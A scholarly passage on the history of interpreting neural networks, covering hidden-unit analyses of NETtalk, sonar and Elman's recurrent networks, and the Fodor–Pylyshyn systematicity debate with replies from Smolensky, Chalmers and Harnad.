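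### Three networks with different weights

Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks that started from different random weights and ended with completely different ones. They could understand some hidden units in each network, but couldn't find units in different networks that had the same function. But the trees had the same hierarchies, apart from some details.

This is possible because clustering depends only on the distances between patterns. If two hidden units swap places, along with their connections, every distance stays the same. The distances can even match when no unit in one network corresponds to any unit in the other. Here are made-up patterns for three items in two networks, each with two hidden units:

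| Item | Network A | Network B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0.80, 0.50) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 2 | (0.20, 0.50) | (0.29, 0.29) |
| 3 | (0.50, 0.90) | (0.22, 0.78) |

In network A, the first unit separates item 1 from item 2, and the second unit has the same activity for both. In network B, both units separate them equally. In both networks, items 1 and 2 are about 0.6 apart and item 3 is about 0.5 from each, so clustering gives the same tree, even though only network A has a unit with the same activity for items 1 and 2.

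Sejnowski and Rosenberg thought the invariant properties of a network would appear in "functional groupings of cells", not in single cells or synapses, and that a detailed map of the connections in the cortex might therefore reveal little about how it works. This view is almost the opposite of Barlow's first dogma, which held that describing single cells is enough. It also goes further than the evidence from NETtalk. The comparison covered only three networks and rested on how similar their trees looked. The networks also shared training words and input and output codes, any of which could account for the agreement.

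If NETtalk is typical, Hinton's family-tree network would probably still separate the English from the Italians if trained again, but it might spread that distinction over several units, as happened in the re-implementation.

### Rosenberg's analysis of the vowels

Rosenberg's follow-up removed the articulatory features from the output. His network had the same window and 80 hidden units, but 55 output units, one for each phoneme or special symbol. Feldman, who had argued for single-unit codes because they were easier to read, suggested using local codes for both input and output. With a local code, any two phonemes are equally different in the training targets, so resemblances between them in the hidden layer can't come from the output code.

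He trained the network with ten passes through 16,000 dictionary words, then recorded its hidden units on 1,000 words it had not been trained on. For each of 48 phonemes, he averaged the activity over every case the network got right. He used the correlation between each pair of averages as the measure of similarity.

Clustering again separated vowels from consonants, with two exceptions. This is better evidence for the split than the original analysis provided, because the targets did not favour that division. Rosenberg used a different linkage rule, based on the average distance between two groups, and found similar results with complete linkage.

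Within the two groups, though, the organisation was roughly the reverse of what he and Sejnowski had reported. The vowels grouped by articulation, first by whether the tongue is towards the front of the mouth, as in "beat" and "bit", or the back, as in "boot" and "father", and then by its height. The consonants grouped mostly by letter. One cluster held the sounds at the start of "test", "thin", "this", "shin" and "chin", all of which the letter "t" can represent in some words.

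To examine the vowels more closely, Rosenberg used factor analysis, a method for explaining many measurements with a few underlying quantities. The method starts with the principal components, which are often hard to interpret, so the analyst usually rotates them to get factors that each relate strongly to a few items. For ten simple vowels, three factors accounted for 68% of the variance. The first was strongest for low vowels, as in "caught", "father" and "bat". The second was strongest for the back vowels in "boot" and "book", and the third for the front vowels in "beat" and "bit". The weak vowel at the start of "about" also scored highly on the third factor, which Rosenberg called a bit of an anomaly.

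Labels like "lowness" depend on the rotation and on the analyst's judgment, so Rosenberg added a numerical test. Linguistics textbooks give each vowel a value for height and for place of articulation (how far forward the tongue is). Rosenberg used linear regression to predict these values from the vowels' scores on the three factors. The choice of rotation does not affect this test, because regression finds the best weighted combination of the factors under any rotation. The correlation between predicted and textbook values was 0.96 for both place and height.

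A correlation of 0.96 means that Rosenberg's factors accounted for about 92% of the variance. With only ten vowels, three sets of random numbers would account for a third of the variance on average, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the fit.

### Checking the network's errors

If the hidden patterns for two vowels are similar, the network should confuse them more often than it confuses dissimilar ones. Rosenberg ran the same 1,000 words through the network again and counted how often it gave each phoneme in place of every other. The network made few errors, and the most consistent confusions were within four pairs of consonants. There were more confusions among the vowels, which formed three main clusters: front, back and not high. A regression on factors from the errors gave correlations of 0.87 for place and 0.85 for height, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

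This check connects the analysis to the network's behaviour, which the NETtalk paper's clustering did not do directly. An arrangement of hidden patterns might not affect the output, but the errors suggest that this one did. However, the errors aren't independent evidence that the arrangement is about articulation. The output depends entirely on the hidden layer, so similar hidden patterns will tend to produce similar errors whatever made the patterns similar.

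### A map in the spelling

Rosenberg then asked why a network that had received no information about tongues or mouths would arrange vowels by articulation. He went back to the dictionary and counted how often each letter spelled each of the ten vowels. His percentages for six of them are:

| Vowel as in | a | e | i | o | u | y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "boot" | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 45.7 | 50.5 | 0.0 |
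| "book" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| "caught" | 42.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 57.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "father" | 32.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 66.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "beat" | 0.0 | 35.4 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 39.1 |
| "bit" | 2.1 | 17.9 | 76.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.0 |

Vowels that are close together in the mouth tend to share letters. The vowels in "boot" and "book" are both split about evenly between "o" and "u", while the vowels in "beat" and "father" have almost no letters in common. Rosenberg repeated the factor analysis and regression on the spelling percentages, with no network involved:

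| Source of the factors | Number of factors | Correlation with place | Correlation with height |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden-unit activity | 3 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| The network's errors | 4 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Spelling percentages | 4 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Spelling alone therefore predicts place of articulation about as well as the hidden units do. Rosenberg concluded that the spelling patterns "go far in explaining" his earlier results. He believed nobody had described this regularity of English before, and he pointed out that it helps people who sound out a word make a good guess at its spelling.

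Training may not be necessary to produce the map of place. Before training, the weights are small and random, and the hidden units respond almost linearly. The average hidden pattern for a phoneme is then roughly a random mixture of its spelling percentages and the letters that usually surround it, so phonemes that share letters would start out with similar patterns. Von der Malsburg had examined his cells before learning, so he could say how much learning had changed them. Rosenberg's spelling analysis partly makes up for the lack of such a comparison by showing how much structure the data contained.

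Height is a better candidate for something the network learned. Its correlation was 0.96 in the hidden units but only 0.79 in the spelling, which wasn't statistically significant. Rosenberg suggested that predicting height requires information from several letters at once. If so, a network given only one letter at a time should be slower to learn height, but he did not report training one. With only ten vowels, the difference between 0.96 and 0.79 is also uncertain.

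The spelling table also helps to reconcile the two analyses. If similar vowels share letters, grouping vowels by letter may produce much the same tree as grouping them by articulation. But similar consonants, such as /b/ and /d/, have different spellings, so their arrangement should follow sound when the output code contains articulatory features and spelling when it doesn't. The two studies found this pattern. However, they also differed in their training words, in whether they averaged over phonemes or letter-sound pairs, and in how they measured similarity, so the output code may not be the whole explanation.

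Averaging over phonemes also leaves out how the network handles exceptions. NETtalk learned to pronounce the "f" in "of" as /v/, although the letter has that sound in no other word it was trained on. Rosenberg reported that he and Sejnowski had done a separate clustering of the hidden patterns for the letter "c" in different contexts, and had found regularities even among the irregular cases.

### A classifier for sonar echoes

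Researchers could use letters and phonemes to describe what they found in NETtalk, but the sonar task in *Analysis of Hidden Units in a Layered Network Trained to Classify Sonar Targets* (Gorman and Sejnowski, 1988) had no such ready-made vocabulary. The network classified sonar echoes as coming from either a metal cylinder or a rock of similar shape. The data consisted of 208 echoes, each reduced to 60 numbers for the energy in different frequency bands.

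In one set of experiments, they trained networks on 104 echoes and tested them on the other 104. The best networks, with 12 hidden units, classified an average of 90.4% of the test echoes correctly. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new echo the label of the most similar training echo, classified 82.7% correctly, or about eight fewer echoes. They chose the two sets so that both contained echoes from every angle, and the networks did somewhat worse when the echoes were divided at random.

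Gorman and Sejnowski related the hidden units to features of the signal by studying the units' incoming weights. This is more practical than in NETtalk because the 60 inputs have a natural order, so a unit's weights form a profile across the frequency bands. Gorman and Sejnowski also judged the network's strategy comparable to that of three trained listeners, who got between 88% and 97% right on 100 echoes. But the listeners may have used information in the raw sound that the 60 inputs left out, so similar scores don't establish that the listeners and the network relied on the same features.

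Interest in hidden units soon spread beyond research journals. In August 1989 the computer magazine *BYTE* published a seven-page article by Touretzky and Pomerleau (1989), *What's hidden in the hidden units?*. They returned to the subject in *Understanding Neural Network Internal Representations through Hidden Unit Sensitivity Analysis* (1993), a paper for a conference on autonomous systems. Other researchers applied cluster analysis to networks that process sentences, where the dispute was over whether the activation patterns had parts.

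## Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection that patterns lack parts

Cluster analysis can show that two hidden patterns are similar, but similarity doesn't fully describe a thought. The thoughts that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John are closely similar because they involve the same people and the same relation, but they differ in how these parts fit together. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the patterns in a network have no parts of this kind and therefore can't explain how people think. If they were right, an analyst who labels a pattern "John loves Mary" has no reason to expect anything in the network to correspond to "Mary".

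### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed with connectionists that minds contain states that represent the world. They disagreed about how those states relate to one another. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The explanation is constituent structure. The two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement.
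3. The nodes of a network don't have parts in this sense. All that one node can do to another is excite or inhibit it.
4. A network is therefore wrong as a theory of thought, unless it is only the machinery on which a symbol system runs.

Fodor and Pylyshyn supported the first premise by comparing a speaker with someone who has memorised a phrase book. The phrase-book learner might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like this, although they do have gaps in vocabulary, which people learn one word at a time. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that animals are systematic too, and were prepared to bet that any animal that can learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle can also learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square.

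Fodor and Pylyshyn also used an older argument, from productivity, which holds that people can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences and so must build them from a limited stock of parts. Connectionists rejected the premise that this ability is unlimited. Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that people can barely process "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which has only two clauses inside the main one. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that other nested sentences are easy, such as the nursery rhyme about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat. But they preferred to argue from systematicity, which requires no assumption about unlimited abilities.

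The second premise comes from grammar. Suppose that English allows any sentence consisting of a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase, and that "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases. Then "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" are both sentences, and anyone who learns the rule knows both. If each sentence were a single symbol without parts, someone could know one without knowing the other, just as someone can understand "rabbit" without understanding "tree". Fodor and Pylyshyn added that each word must mean roughly the same thing wherever it occurs. Idioms don't meet this condition, so knowing "kicked" and "bucket" doesn't help anyone understand "the man kicked the bucket" when it means that he died.

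Parts also matter for reasoning. A symbolic program with a rule that turns "P&Q" into "P" can apply it to "(A or B or C) & (D or E or F)" the first time it processes that expression. A network that goes from an "A&B" node to an "A" node typically does so because the two nodes were active together in training, and that association alone doesn't enable it to go from "C&D" to "C".

The fourth step allows for networks that do have the right structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, and that the symbols on the machine's tape would then have parts. But in that case, they argued, a theory of thought would be a theory of those symbols, and the network would have the same role as the transistors in a computer.

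### Labels and features

Node labels belong only to a network's diagram. A node labeled "A&B" doesn't contain A, although it looks as if it does, which is why connectionist diagrams seem to conflict with the third premise. Fodor and Pylyshyn noted a complication in Dana Ballard's theorem-proving network, where a procedure works out the wiring from the labels. The labels therefore affect what the network does, but only while someone is building it. The letter tables in Touretzky and Hinton's production system had the same role.

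Spreading a concept over many units doesn't give it constituents either, because constituents are parts with meanings of their own, like "Mary" in "John loves Mary". A pattern of 100 activities has 100 pieces, but if only the whole pattern has a meaning, it is as simple a symbol as a single unit.

Many connectionists thought that the pieces did have meanings. They described units as standing for microfeatures, properties finer than everyday concepts. Smolensky illustrated this by taking the features active for a cup with coffee in it and removing those active for an empty cup. This left a pattern for coffee, with features such as hot liquid, a burnt smell and brown liquid touching porcelain. But that pattern represents coffee as it appears in a cup. Ground coffee in a can would leave a different pattern, with no liquid in it. Smolensky concluded that coffee has a family of similar patterns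 rather than one that recurs unchanged in every context.

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this confused parts with definitions. A bachelor is by definition an unmarried man, but the phrase "is an unmarried man" is not part of the phrase "is a bachelor". In the same way, "has a handle" may help define the concept of a cup without being part of it the way "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary". Features alone also can't represent who does what to whom, because "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have the same set of features, {John, loves, Mary}.

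The obvious remedy is to build the role into the feature, as Hinton had suggested with his separate patterns for "John" and "John as agent". "John loves Mary" then becomes {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}. Fodor and Pylyshyn showed that this fails when someone has two thoughts at once. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally" both give the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient}.

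More specific features, such as "John-as-agent-of-loving-Mary", would separate the two, but the number of features would grow very quickly. With 100 people and 100 verbs, there would be 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 features of this type for agents alone. Even these would not distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary".

Role features also leave systematicity unexplained. If "John-agent" and "John-patient" are separate primitive features, they have nothing in common except their spelling, so a system could have one without the other. Hinton's family-tree network, for example, has one unit for Colin as the subject of a question and another for Colin as an answer, and only training links them. If Colin had never been an answer in training, the network would not have learned to produce him as one.

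### Replies to the premises

According to *Systematicity redux* (2009), a defence of the argument, some critics denied the first premise, that people are systematic, and others claimed not to understand it. But in most of their replies, connectionists accepted that thought is at least largely systematic and attacked the third premise.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed out that connectionists had made many attempts to represent structure in networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. One such attempt, BoltzCONS, stored lists and trees as triples. But because it carried out standard list operations, Fodor and Pylyshyn could call it an implementation of a symbol system.

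In *Connectionism and compositionality* (1993), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that the objection proves too much. Fodor and Pylyshyn analyse a small network with one node per concept, then say that nothing would change if each node were a pattern over many units. Those two cases cover every possible network, so if the argument works, it proves that no network can represent structure, including one that implements a Turing machine. Everyone agrees that such a network can. Chalmers compared the argument to a proof that life can't arise on any planet, with an exception for Earth because we already know about life here. If networks that implement Turing machines are an exception, there may be others.

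Fodor and Pylyshyn had a partial answer in their distinction between levels. When a network implements a Turing machine, its individual units need not represent anything in the machine's language, but the symbols on the simulated tape do, and those symbols have parts. The argument then applies only to networks whose meaningful states lack parts. Determining whether a particular trained network is one of these requires analyzing it to find out which of its states carry meaning and how those states combine.

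Chalmers traced the mistake to an assumption that each concept has a fixed place in the network. A network with one unit per concept can represent "John loves Mary" only by turning on the units for John, loves and Mary, which are the same units it would turn on for "Mary loves John". A symbol on a computer's tape can move, so its position can show its role. A pattern for John can also show his role if it changes with that role, even when it stays on the same group of units.

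### Binding names to roles

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, described a general way of doing this, which he began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He treated a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In "John loves Mary", John fills the role of lover and Mary fills the role of loved. Every filler and every role has its own vector. To bind a filler f to a role r, multiply each number in f by each number in r. This gives the tensor product f ⊗ r, which has one binding unit for each pair of numbers. To represent the whole structure s, add up its bindings:

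s = Σ f_i ⊗ r_i

For two vectors, this is the outer product that Kohonen and Anderson used for their associative memories. They stored it in the weights of a network, whereas here it is a pattern of activity.

For a small example, let John be (1, 3) and Mary be (2, 1). Let the lover role be (1, 1) and the loved role be (1, 2). "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" then look like this:

| Binding unit | John as lover | Mary as loved | "John loves Mary" | "Mary loves John" |
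| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filler 1 × role 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Filler 1 × role 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Filler 2 × role 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Filler 2 × role 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The example leaves out the verb, which would need a third role and therefore longer role vectors.

The two sentences use the same vectors for John and Mary, but their patterns differ in the second and fourth units. An analyst who recorded only the first and third units could not tell who loves whom, because both role vectors begin with 1 and those units are therefore the same in both patterns.

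To find out who the lover is, Smolensky uses an unbinding vector, one whose overlap with the lover role is 1 and whose overlap with every other role is 0. Here it is (2, −1), since 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1 and 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. Apply it to each filler's pair of units in "John loves Mary":

- 2 × 3 − 1 × 5 = 1
- 2 × 4 − 1 × 5 = 3

The result, (1, 3), is John. The unbinding vector for the loved role is (−1, 1), which gives (5 − 3, 5 − 4) = (2, 1), or Mary. Smolensky proved that unbinding recovers each filler exactly whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least as many role units as roles in the structure.

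A simpler method uses the role vector itself instead of the unbinding vector. With (1, 1), the result is (3 + 5, 4 + 5) = (8, 9), which is two parts John and three parts Mary. Smolensky called this contamination intrusion. The size of Mary's share relative to John's is

cos θ × ‖r_loved‖ / ‖r_lover‖

where θ is the angle between the two role vectors and ‖r‖ is the length of r. In the example this comes to 1.5, so an analyst who used the simpler method would conclude that the lover is mostly Mary. Like cross-talk in the associative memories, intrusion disappears if the vectors are orthogonal.

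Many earlier codes are special cases of the tensor product. The input to NETtalk is a tensor product in which each letter and each position in the window has a single unit. Touretzky and Hinton's code for triples is a three-way tensor product with most of the binding units removed.

Tensor products run into Fodor and Pylyshyn's problem of representing two thoughts at once. If a network adds the pattern for "John loves Mary" to the pattern for "Bill loves Sally", the total is the same as for "John loves Sally" and "Bill loves Mary", because the sum doesn't preserve which bindings belong together. Smolensky discussed a version of this problem, and one of his solutions is to define roles by context, so that John fills the role of "lover of Mary" and Bill fills the role of "lover of Sally".

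This resembles the role features that Fodor and Pylyshyn ridiculed, but the new role doesn't have to be a primitive. It can be a tensor product of vectors for "lover" and "Mary", so the same few vectors produce all the combinations. However, each vector added to a product multiplies the number of units needed. If every vector has 100 numbers, a two-way product needs 10,000 units and a three-way product needs a million.

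### Whether the parts are causes

Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that a tensor product doesn't contain its parts. When "John loves Mary" appears on a page, so does "John", and a machine can respond to it. But when the four binding units hold 3, 5, 4 and 5, no unit or group of units holds John's vector. Only the actual activities can cause anything, and in Fodor and McLaughlin's view the vectors that add up to them are imaginary. They concluded that a process can be sensitive to structure only if the whole contains explicit copies of its parts.

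The example supports them in one respect, because the four numbers don't determine the parts. Someone who assumed the role vectors were (1, 0) and (0, 1) would find the fillers (3, 4) and (5, 5) instead of the vectors for John and Mary. Anyone reading the pattern has to know the role vectors or have evidence for them.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder answered by distinguishing two kinds of compositionality. In concatenative compositionality, which is essential to the Classical approach, the whole literally contains its parts, as a written sentence contains its words. Functional compositionality requires only that reliable processes can build the whole from the parts and recover the parts from the whole. Tensor products are functionally compositional. Van Gelder concluded that connectionist representations can be compositional without being Classical.

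With the tensor product, a network can use the parts of a pattern without first recovering them. Fodor and McLaughlin could still object that a network has to recover the parts first, and so would be working as a symbol system, but an example shows otherwise. To turn "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John", a network can leave each filler's first unit unchanged and replace the second with three times the first minus the second. This turns (3, 5) into (3, 4) and (4, 5) into (4, 7), which is the correct pattern. A single layer of fixed connections can do this for any pair of names, and the network never computes the vector for John or for Mary.

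No unit represents a role in this calculation, but the roles explain why one rule works for every pair of names, because the rule exchanges the two role vectors. Whether this means that the roles cause the result was still in dispute years later. In *Connectionism and the problem of systematicity (continued)*, Fodor (1997) considered Smolensky's later proposal that vectors encode Classical trees whose structure explains compositionality "acausally". He thought it sounded like the offer of a free lunch.

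### Turning active sentences into passive ones

Chalmers had tested the same issue in 1990 with a network that learned its own code. He used sentences such as "John loves Michael" and their passive forms ("Michael is loved by John"). With five choices for each name and for the verb, there are 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones.

He encoded them with a recursive auto-associative memory (RAAM), a design by Jordan Pollack. The network has 39 input units, 13 hidden units and 39 output units. Each word turns on one of 13 input units, and the network takes in three words at a time and learns to reproduce them. Because the information must pass through the hidden layer, the 13 hidden activities become a compressed code for the three words. This code is the same size as the code for a single word, so it can be fed back in as part of a larger structure. The network encodes passive sentences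 by first compressing phrases such as "is loved" and then combining the results. The second half of the network, from the hidden layer to the output, decodes a pattern back into its parts.

After this network had learned all 250 sentences, Chalmers trained a second network to turn the code for an active sentence into the code for its passive form. This network had three layers of 13 units each. He trained it on 75 randomly chosen pairs and tested it on the other 50 active sentences. All 50 outputs decoded to the correct passive sentence. Going from passive to active worked equally well.

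A network that had memorised 75 separate associations would have failed on most of the new sentences, so the codes must contain something that corresponds to the positions of the names and the verb. Chalmers concluded that the network operates on the structure directly, without first extracting the words as a Classical program would. The scores alone are weaker evidence for this, because the second network has 13 hidden units that might separate the names before recombining them, and Chalmers does not analyse what those units do in his 1993 account.

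The test was also easier than it looks because the encoder had already learned all 250 sentences, including the ones in the test, so only the transformation was new. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* reports that Chalmers had noted that the encoder's ability to generalise was limited when it learned only a random sample of the sentences. The later study attributed this to his choice of codes for the words rather than the encoder's design, and achieved 100% generalisation with different codes.

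Each name also fills each position in 25 of the 125 active sentences, so it would have appeared there in about 15 of the 75 training sentences. The test therefore involved new combinations of names, but no familiar name in an unfamiliar position. Chalmers meant only to show that a network of this kind can exist, not to model how people learn, since people don't need to hear more than half of all possible sentences before they can form passives.

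### Possible or necessary

Fodor and McLaughlin had anticipated this sort of result and thought it missed the point. They accepted that someone might wire a network so that it can represent "a loves b" if and only if it can represent "b loves a". But one could equally wire it so that the second representation is something unrelated, such as "the last of the Mohicans". They argued that systematicity is a law about minds, so a theory has to explain why minds must be systematic, not just how they could be.

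Chalmers called this a red herring. If someone rewired a human brain slightly, it might stop being systematic too, and nobody thinks this makes human systematicity an accident. He asked instead whether a system would still become systematic if it developed in different conditions. Connectionists would need to identify the property that makes certain networks systematic and then explain why normal development always leads to it. He admitted they had done only the first, because so little was known about development.

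Symbol systems don't guarantee systematicity either. A grammar could put subjects and objects in separate classes of noun phrase, and a speaker who knew "John" only as a subject could then say "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn cited evidence from Steven Pinker that children never go through a stage in which noun phrases have a different internal structure in the two positions. But this finding about children doesn't follow from having symbols with parts. If an architecture has to make systematicity inevitable, the Classical one also needs extra assumptions.

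Hadley, a cognitive scientist at Simon Fraser University, also rejected Fodor and McLaughlin's argument. He pointed out that if they were right, it was doubtful whether any existing connectionist system would do better than Smolensky's.

Philosophers did not settle the question. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) reports that its authors knew of no major supporter of the Classical view who had conceded in print that a network explained systematicity without symbols. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's reasoning fails, but that their conclusion is not refuted by the examples from Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers.

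Chalmers thought both sides had given the issue too much weight. He argued that even if networks handled sentence structure exactly as symbol systems do, they would not be mere implementations of a Classical mind, because structure matters much less in perception, motor control and memory. He compared Fodor and Pylyshyn to a behaviourist who insists that any theory of mind must explain conditioning, and concludes that every successful theory therefore implements behaviourism.

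### Elman's sentence-predicting networks

Smolensky designed his codes, and Chalmers gave his encoder the grammatical structure of each sentence. Jeffrey Elman, at the University of California, San Diego, gave his networks only a stream of words and trained them to predict the next one. He then examined the hidden units to see whether the networks had learned any grammar.

His design, the simple recurrent network, has context units that hold a copy of the previous hidden pattern. At each step, the hidden units receive the current word and this copy, so they can carry forward information from earlier in the sentence, and training determines what information they carry.

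Elman's 1990 network learned sentences of two or three words. Its hidden patterns distinguished nouns from verbs and, among the nouns, animate from inanimate things and humans from animals. A word belongs to these categories wherever it occurs, but its grammatical role depends on the sentence. For example, "window" is the subject of "The window broke" and the object of "The boy broke the window". In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) therefore tried sentences in which these roles matter.

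A small grammar generated the sentences, which could contain relative clauses, as in "boys who Mary chases feed cats". Verbs had to agree with their subjects. Verbs like "chase" required an object, verbs like "see" could appear with or without one, and verbs like "live" never took one. Each word turned on a single input unit, so nothing in the input indicated that "boy" and "boys" were related or that either was a noun.

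The network could not learn the full range of sentences when trained on all of them from the start. Elman succeeded by training it in four phases, each with five passes through 10,000 sentences. The first phase had no relative clauses, and the share of sentences with them rose to 25%, 50% and then 75% in the later phases.

Nobody can predict the next word with certainty, so Elman compared the network's outputs with the actual probability of each word in that context. On new sentences the average error was 0.177, compared with 12.45 before training and 1.92 for a network that activated every word equally. The outputs also partly reflected how the clauses fit together. After "boys who Mary chases", the network predicted a verb that agreed with "boys", although "Mary" was nearer. It didn't predict an object after "chases", which requires one, because "boys" had already filled that role.

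### Number and embedding in the hidden units

To find out how the network did this, Elman recorded the activations of its 70 hidden units as it processed selected sentences. Cluster analysis tends to obscure how a network moves from one pattern to the next, so he plotted each sentence as a path, with one point per word, along the principal components, the directions in which the activations varied most.

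The second component tracked whether the main subject was singular or plural. Elman compared these two sentences, neither of which had occurred in training:

- "boy who boys chase chases boy"
- "boys who boys chase chase boy"

The relative clause is the same in both, so nothing in it indicates which form the main verb should take. The paths stayed apart along the second component throughout the clause and came together once the main verb appeared, when the difference no longer mattered. They also came together after the verb in sentences without a relative clause.

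Other directions carried other grammatical information. In the plane of the first and third components, subject nouns were in a different region from object nouns, and verbs separated according to whether they took an object. The fourth component distinguished nouns from verbs.

Embedding appeared in the plane of the first and eleventh components. A simple sentence such as "boy chases boy" traced a characteristic path from subject to verb to object. A relative clause traced a similar path that started near the noun it described and was shifted left and slightly down. In "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", the second relative clause was shifted again. The pattern began to break down after about three levels. This affected sentences with one clause in the middle of another, where the network has to return to an earlier subject, more than sentences that add clauses at the end. People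 also have more trouble with clauses in the middle.

The network didn't need to distinguish the second relative clause in that sentence from the first to predict the next word, but it did so anyway. Analysts therefore can't conclude from a distinction in the hidden units that the network needs it for the task.

The evidence for number is better than the evidence for embedding. The second component accounts for more variation than any except the first, and the difference along it lasts exactly as long as the task requires. The eleventh accounts for much less, and 70 components give 2,415 possible pairs to plot, so an analyst who looks through enough of them has a good chance of finding a neat plot by chance alone. Elman reported that his pattern held for all sentences of the same grammatical form, which makes an accident less likely. But he didn't change the activity along either component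 to see whether the predictions changed, so the evidence for both is correlational.

Elman concluded that a word's representation depends on its context, whereas in Fodor and Pylyshyn's picture a word stays the same when it becomes part of a sentence. His network has no hidden pattern for a word on its own, because every hidden pattern also reflects the words before it. He compared words to the numbers in a combination lock. Each number moves the lock into a new state, and its effect depends on the numbers before it. When the lock opens, the numbers are no longer physically present, but they caused the state it is in. The comparison is imperfect, because a real lock has only one correct combination and the network accepts many. Van Gelder's term for this kind of structure is functional compositionality.

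The drawback of this flexibility is that the network doesn't guarantee that a word will work the same way in every position. One test is to train a network on sentences in which a certain noun is only a subject, and then use the noun as an object. People pass this test easily. Someone who hears "Zelda saw the dog" can understand "the dog saw Zelda" without having encountered the name as an object. Hadley called this ability strong systematicity. In 1994 he examined six well-known models, including those of Elman, Chalmers and Smolensky, and found that none had clearly demonstrated it. For some of the models, the training sentences had probably already included every word in every position.

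## Harnad on meaning supplied by the reader

Harnad accepted Fodor and Pylyshyn's criticism of networks, but he thought symbol systems also had a serious weakness. He named it the "symbol grounding problem" in 1987, while working on how people learn categories. In 1989 he took up the philosopher John Searle's attack on symbolic AI. He also proposed a "Total Turing Test", which a machine passes only if it can deal with objects as well as talk about them. His 1990 paper combined these ideas.

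### Eight criteria for a symbol system

Harnad wanted a definition of "symbolic" that would exclude things that merely look rule-governed. In shortened form, his criteria for a symbol system are:

1. It has arbitrary physical tokens, such as marks on paper or events in a computer.
2. Explicit rules govern what happens to the tokens.
3. The rules are themselves tokens or strings of tokens.
4. The rules respond only to the shapes of the tokens and ignore their meanings.
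5. The rules combine and recombine tokens.
6. Some tokens are primitive.
7. Others are strings composed of primitive tokens.
8. The whole system and all its parts have a systematic interpretation, for example as describing states of affairs.

A thermostat, which Touretzky had also used as an example, fails this test. A rule describes its behaviour accurately, but nothing inside it represents the rule.

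The eighth criterion matters most for interpreting networks. Suppose a light on a car's dashboard comes on when a door is open. A driver can read it as "a door is open", but this interpretation is isolated, because no part of the light means "door" and could be reused in a signal that means "the door is locked". The interpretation of arithmetic is systematic, because "2" and "+" must keep the same meanings in every formula.

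Harnad concluded that a network's internal states can have isolated interpretations, "like everything else", but that networks fail his seventh and eighth criteria for a symbol system. Their patterns of connections don't decompose and recombine according to a formal syntax with a systematic interpretation. An analyst's label for a hidden unit may therefore be accurate without showing that the network uses symbols.

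Harnad relied on Fodor and Pylyshyn for this verdict, so it is open to the same replies as theirs. Smolensky's tensor products, for instance, do combine systematically. But Harnad thought networks escape the grounding problem only as long as they aren't meant to be symbol systems. Touretzky and Hinton's memory for triples illustrates the problem, because its patterns stand for letters, which stand for something only if a reader decides they do.

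### Learning Chinese from a dictionary

Harnad took his first example of the problem from Searle, who in 1980 imagined carrying out by hand a program that answers messages in Chinese as well as a native speaker. Searle, who knows no Chinese, would match symbols by their shapes and understand nothing, so a computer running the same program would not understand Chinese either. Harnad compared the program's symbols to the print in a book, because their meaning is parasitic on the minds of readers. He called the meaning of a person's thoughts intrinsic, since a thought about a cat is about a cat whether or not anyone else interprets it.

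Harnad's own example has two versions. In the first, someone has to learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads to more Chinese words, so the learner keeps looking up words without finding out what any of them mean. Harnad considered this difficult but perhaps possible, because cryptologists have done something similar with ancient languages by drawing on a first language and their experience of the world.

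In the second version, the learner has no first language and must learn Chinese from the dictionary alone. Harnad thought this was impossible, even with access to the whole of Chinese literature. A purely symbolic model of the mind faces this version of the task.

Fodor and others replied that symbols get their meanings when the system is connected to the world "in the right way". Harnad answered that finding the right way is almost the whole problem of explaining cognition. If every word in the dictionary were already connected to the right objects, the learner would hardly need the definitions. But he limited his argument to theories of the mind. An automated dictionary can be useful even if its symbols have no intrinsic meaning.

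### The hermeneutic hall of mirrors

Programmers can easily forget that they are supplying the meanings. Harnad called this the "hermeneutic hall of mirrors" (hermeneutics is the study of interpretation). He described programs that answer questions about a scene sensibly until it turns out that they don't know a phone is still there after someone hangs up and leaves the room. People don't have such gaps, so he doubted that these programs knew anything at all. He suggested that training computers in Chinese code might keep programmers from reading too much into the results, although the tasks of the time were so simple that someone would probably decode them.

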